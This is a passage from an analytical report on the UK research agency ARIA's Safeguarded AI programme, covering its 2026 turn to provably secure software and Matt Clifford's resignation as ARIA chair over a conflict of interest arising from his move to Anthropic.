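Ammann signed the new thesis in May 2026, soon after succeeding Dalrymple, the AISI adviser, as director. The thesis no longer mentions AISI, but a change of plan explains this better than the change of director. Ammann dropped the whole section on international collaboration, which had included the paragraph on AISI. She had also worked on the link with AISI herself, speaking for ARIA when AISI launched the Alignment Project, and ARIA already had a collaboration agreement with AISI by then.

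That change affected the part of the programme where Bengio's other job should have been most useful. In 2024, Dalrymple hoped to persuade rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He used a simple game theory model to argue that they could rationally agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted AI still delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Success would require a worldwide scientific consensus, which few people were better placed to build than Bengio, who chaired a report backed by 30 countries.

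By May 2026, ARIA considered a timely consensus less likely and decided to concentrate on making society more resilient. Three months earlier, Bengio's report had covered mathematical guarantees in one short, fairly sceptical paragraph. There is no evidence that the report influenced ARIA's decision, and Ammann gave no reason in the thesis for expecting less agreement. But if ARIA had hoped that Bengio would link the programme to the summit process, that hope had produced few results.

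### The turn to cybersecurity

Dalrymple's departure as director appears to be a normal result of ARIA's term limits. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Programme Directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served almost three. He became the programme's technical adviser.

Ammann had helped run the programme from the start. In *New executive team and board PIBBSS*, she recalled that Dalrymple had encouraged her to apply to ARIA when she was running PIBBSS, a research organisation she had co-founded. Dalrymple may well have had some say in who succeeded him, but Ammann, as his deputy, was an obvious choice regardless of his AISI role.

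Under Ammann, the programme concentrated on proving that important software is secure. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas ordinary security work finds and repairs them one at a time. Such proofs have been very slow for people to write for large programs, and ARIA wanted to find out whether AI could now write them fast enough. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) cites, as part of the case for this, Anthropic's work on the security of the Firefox browser and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to a powerful model to secure their software.

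ARIA first offered £20 million for teams working in eight-week sprints, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. By mid-October 2026 it had chosen eight projects, with total funding of £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. The average of £2.75 million per project is in line with the £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team advertised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* for a further round that closed on 31 October. Including the £18 million it had moved into tools, ARIA had now put about two-thirds of the programme's £59 million into its new direction.

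Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's new chief executive, is a more direct explanation for this than AISI, though AISI also works on cyber risks and could plausibly have prompted it. At DARPA, Fisher led HACMS, a programme that used mathematical proofs to protect software. Some of that software, including software on a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple cited HACMS in the November 2025 interview, when Fisher was about to join ARIA, and suggested a mathematically verified firewall as the first demonstration. DARPA had tried the central idea about a decade earlier, well before anyone held posts at both ARIA and AISI.

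Clifford may have influenced the programme through Fisher. As ARIA's chair, he presumably appointed her, while ARIA's register still listed him on AISI's advisory board. The appointment could be his largest effect on Safeguarded AI, and it is the only one in which he clearly had a formal say. It is hard to see how AISI affected it, though. ARIA took its system of Programme Directors from DARPA and called Fisher the standout candidate in an exceptional field, so a chair with no other public post would also have had good reason to hire her.

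### Who runs the programme now

Between May and mid-October 2026, ARIA also moved Safeguarded AI from the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". It does not appear to have explained the move publicly. The new name suits the programme, which is now mostly about software security in general.

It is unclear who leads the programme. In mid-October, ARIA still listed Ammann as Programme Director. By November, the team list included neither her nor a replacement, although the same page still carried the old announcement of her promotion. *Nora Ammann*, an undated profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, describes her as running the programme, but it may predate the change to the list. She may have left ARIA, moved within it, or been removed from the list by mistake.

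Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who came from Oxford, is listed as Science + Technology Lead, the title Ammann held before she became director. He is therefore the person most likely to be running the programme day to day. He has no known post at AISI. Dalrymple is still listed as technical adviser and is the only team member with a recorded role at AISI, last confirmed in January 2026.

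## Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic and the handling of conflicts of interest

In September 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Five days after the job became public, he announced that he would step down. ARIA and the government already had rules for conflicts of interest, and officials had applied them to Clifford before the announcement.

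### The safeguards before 2026

ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) applies to anyone working with the agency, which would include an adviser such as Bengio. Under the policy, a conflict exists when a second interest could impair or influence someone's judgement in their role, even if it has not yet done so. The interest can be non-financial, such as an unpaid post elsewhere. People must also disclose perceived conflicts, which are those an outsider could reasonably believe exist.

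They have to do this on their first day, and again as soon as they reasonably believe a new conflict has arisen or is likely to. ARIA then either tells them in writing that it sees no conflict or proposes a plan for managing the conflict. If the two sides cannot agree on the plan, ARIA settles it in consultation with the chief executive or a non-executive board member.

Besides recusal, the policy allows "validation", in which a colleague with no conflict shadows someone's decisions to check that they followed due process. This would have suited Dalrymple, who could hardly have recused himself from running his own programme whenever AISI came up. No plan for him or Bengio is public, and ARIA may have decided that neither needed one.

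The government's agreements with Hogarth and Clifford dealt mainly with their investments. When Hogarth took over the Taskforce in June 2023, he held shares in four companies within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He has since sold his shares in the first three at their June 2023 value, according to DSIT, so he could not profit from anything the Taskforce did to help those companies. He also arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI.

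Hogarth had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and could not share what he learned as chair with his outside interests. He agreed to let others at his venture capital firm make investment decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

When Clifford became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, DSIT mostly froze his AI holdings instead of making him sell them. He could not make new investments in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure, or change his existing stakes in those fields without written permission. He agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than its value when he signed, and had sold it by February. He also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. He could take no part in investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he had co-founded, until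 ten weeks after the appointment ended.

Freezing an adviser's investments stops him from trading on what he learns in government, but it is a weaker safeguard than selling them because he still gains if his advice helps a company he partly owns. But selling dozens of stakes in small private companies can take years, and few investors would accept a public post that required it.

DSIT published conditions only for Clifford's adviser job, and none for his seat on AISI's advisory board. He had to tell the permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, if he saw a conflict with his other posts. DSIT did not expect one, which was sensible financially because the three posts did not give him competing commercial interests. It gave less attention to ARIA's independence from ministers, which a chair who also works for the Prime Minister could weaken even without gaining financially.

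### What recusal can and cannot prevent

Recusal works best when it is clear in advance which decisions a person with a conflict should avoid. If ARIA had to choose between Anthropic and a rival as a supplier of AI tools, a chair who works for Anthropic could decline the papers, leave the room and take no part in the vote. He would then have no direct way to steer the contract, and the minutes could record his absence.

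Recusal is much less useful against knowledge that someone already has. For example, ARIA's board might hear in March that a promising start-up it funds has only six months' money left, and the chair might join a company that buys start-ups in September. He would have no ARIA decision to avoid, because the meeting took place months earlier. A duty of confidentiality would forbid him from passing the information on, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it affected his advice to his new employer.

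Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, made a similar argument in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026). He objected that an Anthropic executive would see confidential information about the value and activities of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He counted at least four start-ups Anthropic had bought in 2026, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million.

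Conflicts of interest are also hard to manage in broad funding decisions. If ARIA moves money from climate research to AI, Anthropic may benefit along with all its competitors. A chair who leaves the room for every such discussion will miss much of the agency's work, but staying will often mean discussing his employer's market. Conflicts over Safeguarded AI would have been especially hard to manage, since ARIA now wants the leading companies' models to use the tools it funds.

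### From the job offer to the resignation

McDonald, the science minister, said officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. Clifford said his first term at ARIA ended in August, so officials probably heard about the job a couple of weeks before his second term began. The end of the first term would have been a natural time for him to leave.

Instead, they assessed the conflict under the government's code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed terms with the interim permanent secretary of the business department. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic. There would also be safeguards to stop Anthropic gaining an advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

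The job became public on 2 September. As managing director of international affairs, Clifford would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, according to the technology news site The Stack. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role* described the post as full-time. Those governments presumably included the UK's, whose ministers fund ARIA and choose its chair.

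Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, the AI minister. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the plan "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. She also asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

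On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a successor.

It is unclear how voluntary the decision was. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be accurate if he concluded that his position was untenable before anyone told him so.

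On the day of the announcement, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent Reynolds six questions. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when Clifford had told the department about the job, what the recusal terms were and which criteria officials had used to judge them adequate. He wanted the government to publish its assessments and advice. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly, even though the committee scrutinises its work.

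### The defence and the criticism

Clifford has a stronger defence than his quick resignation suggests. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing, and no evidence of it has emerged. The department knew about the job 33 days before the public did, and Clifford accepted the restrictions that officials devised.

ARIA holds a licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, according to reporting by the news site Sifted that The Next Web relayed. Anthropic said Clifford had no involvement in ARIA's commercial discussions with it and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled these discussions behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from a person with a conflict of interest, and used outside lawyers. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, also reported Anthropic's view that Clifford's work with governments would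 not conflict with his work at ARIA.

The account of the ethical wall is plausible, because a part-time chair would not normally negotiate a software licence and Clifford had told Parliament that the board stayed out of individual programmes. However, both organisations had an interest in giving this account, and neither has published documents that would let outsiders check it. The wall also covered only the licence, which was probably the easiest part of the conflict to contain.

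The information problem was harder to solve. Rishi Sunak, who also took a job with Anthropic, is a useful comparison. In its official advice on that job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the government gave weight to the 14 months since he last had access to privileged information and to the fact that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters.

Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reported that Clifford was due to leave his job as the Prime Minister's adviser at the end of July 2025. If he did, he left about 13 months before his Anthropic job became public, so what he had learned in No. 10 was roughly as old as Sunak's information. There was no gap at ARIA, because he was still its chair. McDonald also listed no condition stopping Clifford from dealing with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf, though other rules for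 former advisers may have limited this.

The comparison with Hogarth is less favourable to the government. In 2023 officials decided that Hogarth could not own Anthropic shares while leading the Taskforce that became AISI. Three years later, the business department decided that Clifford could chair ARIA while working full-time at Anthropic. The Taskforce's decisions could affect Anthropic more directly than those of a research funder like ARIA. But a salaried executive has at least as strong a reason to favour a company as a small shareholder does, and also owes it a duty of loyalty.

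Before September 2026, critics seem to have paid little attention to Clifford's holding several public roles. The closest thing to a challenge came in 2024, when Lord Borwick asked about Clifford's independence and Clifford pointed to the benefits for ARIA. Other criticism was about ARIA's closeness to big technology companies. openDemocracy cites an investigation by the news outlet Democracy for Sale, which found that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to US technology firms and venture capital groups. That funding is reasonable to question, but it is poor evidence about Clifford because ARIA's Programme Directors choose what to fund.

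After the resignation, campaigners focused on the movement of people between government and AI companies. Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Darling called for a legally required waiting period before policymakers join companies they were meant to regulate or write policy about. Such a rule would have helped address the concern about Clifford's knowledge of government, but unless it also covered the chairs of public research funders, he could still have gone straight from ARIA to Anthropic.

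### What ministers disclosed

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September, the deadline she had set. His letter gave the dates of the department's assessment and an outline of the August terms. It also set out stricter rules for Clifford's last weeks as chair:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
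- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA had to take care over which sensitive information about the sector it shared.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained chair.
- He could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- If Anthropic took a public position that might clash with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise it as early as possible.

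ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board.

The new rules addressed some weaknesses of ordinary recusal. They covered some decisions that could help Anthropic without naming it, and the ban on partnerships removed the most obvious opportunity for favouritism. But the word "disproportionate" left room for judgement. A grant that let researchers buy access to any leading AI model would help both Anthropic and its competitors, so Clifford could probably have taken part in that decision.

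The letter did not include the assessment, so it is unclear how seriously officials considered asking him to choose between the jobs. It also did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. McDonald expressed confidence in the existing measures but asked officials to consider stronger processes for managing conflicts in the new department.

No published assessment has been found, nor has a reply from Reynolds to Byrne. McDonald's letter addresses some of the same points, including the date officials heard about the job, but does not show when Clifford began talking to Anthropic. ARIA's policy requires people to disclose a conflict once it is reasonably likely to arise, which could be well before they accept an offer. Clifford may have told ARIA earlier than he told the department, or the talks may have been very short.

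No announcement of a new chair has turned up either.

### Clifford's seat on AISI's advisory board

Surprisingly, neither committee chair asked about Clifford's seat on AISI's advisory board, and McDonald's letter does not mention it. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP in a written answer of 3 December, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that AISI has a strong relationship with Anthropic and tests the world's most capable models before their release. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), confirmed a day later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company works with AISI on the safety and security of its models.

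If Clifford was still on the board when he joined Anthropic, one of the company's executives was advising AISI, the government body that tests its products. This would arguably have been a more serious conflict than the one at ARIA. An adviser to AISI might learn which dangerous abilities its researchers planned to test for, or how a competitor's unreleased model had performed. Recusal would also have been difficult, because AISI's work centres on a handful of companies, including Anthropic.

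There is no proof that this happened. ARIA's register still listed the seat in January 2026, but its entry for him was unreliable. The seat may have ended when he left No. 10 in the summer of 2025 or when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office a year later. He may have given it up when he took the Anthropic job, or the board may have stopped meeting. Leung's appointment as AISI's vice-chair in September 2026 would fit any of these possibilities.

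The omission from the letters also has innocent explanations. Onwurah may have known he had left, and McDonald was answering for ARIA's sponsor department, which was no longer responsible for AISI. The question was still worth asking, and the Cabinet Office could answer it by publishing one date.

### What the affair cost ARIA, and whether it affected Safeguarded AI

The conflict was between a public body and a company, not between two of the UK's AI bodies, but Clifford's earlier posts made it worse. Onwurah's letter described him as a former adviser to the Prime Minister as well as ARIA's chair, and Darling's main complaint was about the contacts Clifford had made across government. If he had only chaired ARIA, he would still have faced a conflict, but he would have had less to offer Anthropic and would probably have attracted less attention.

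ARIA's chair resigned almost four years before he was due to leave, and seven months after Kathleen Fisher became chief executive. Two committee chairs publicly questioned ARIA's governance. Because the Secretary of State appoints the chair, the resignation also gave ministers an unexpected chance to choose who leads the board of an agency that is supposed to be independent of them.

There is much less reason to think that Clifford's interests distorted Safeguarded AI. The most suspicious detail is that the programme's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects cited Anthropic's work on Firefox and Project Glasswing. But Ammann had signed the new thesis in May, more than two months before officials heard about Clifford's job. Using proofs to secure software was also a much older idea, and Glasswing was so prominent in AI security news that spring that most people writing a similar call would have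 mentioned it.

If a conflict of interest had distorted the programme, there would probably be some evidence of it, such as a rule requiring teams to use Anthropic's models or a grant that the board had pushed through. None has emerged, and coverage of the resignation mentions no deal between ARIA and Anthropic other than the licence. ARIA chose its eight cybersecurity projects by mid-October, while Clifford was probably still chair, but he was under the stricter rules for at least the last few weeks of that process.

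The ban on partnerships is the only documented consequence that could have affected the programme. For seven weeks after McDonald's letter, ARIA could not agree a partnership with one of the companies whose models it hoped would use Safeguarded AI's tools. There is no sign that ARIA was considering such a partnership, so the ban may have had no practical effect.
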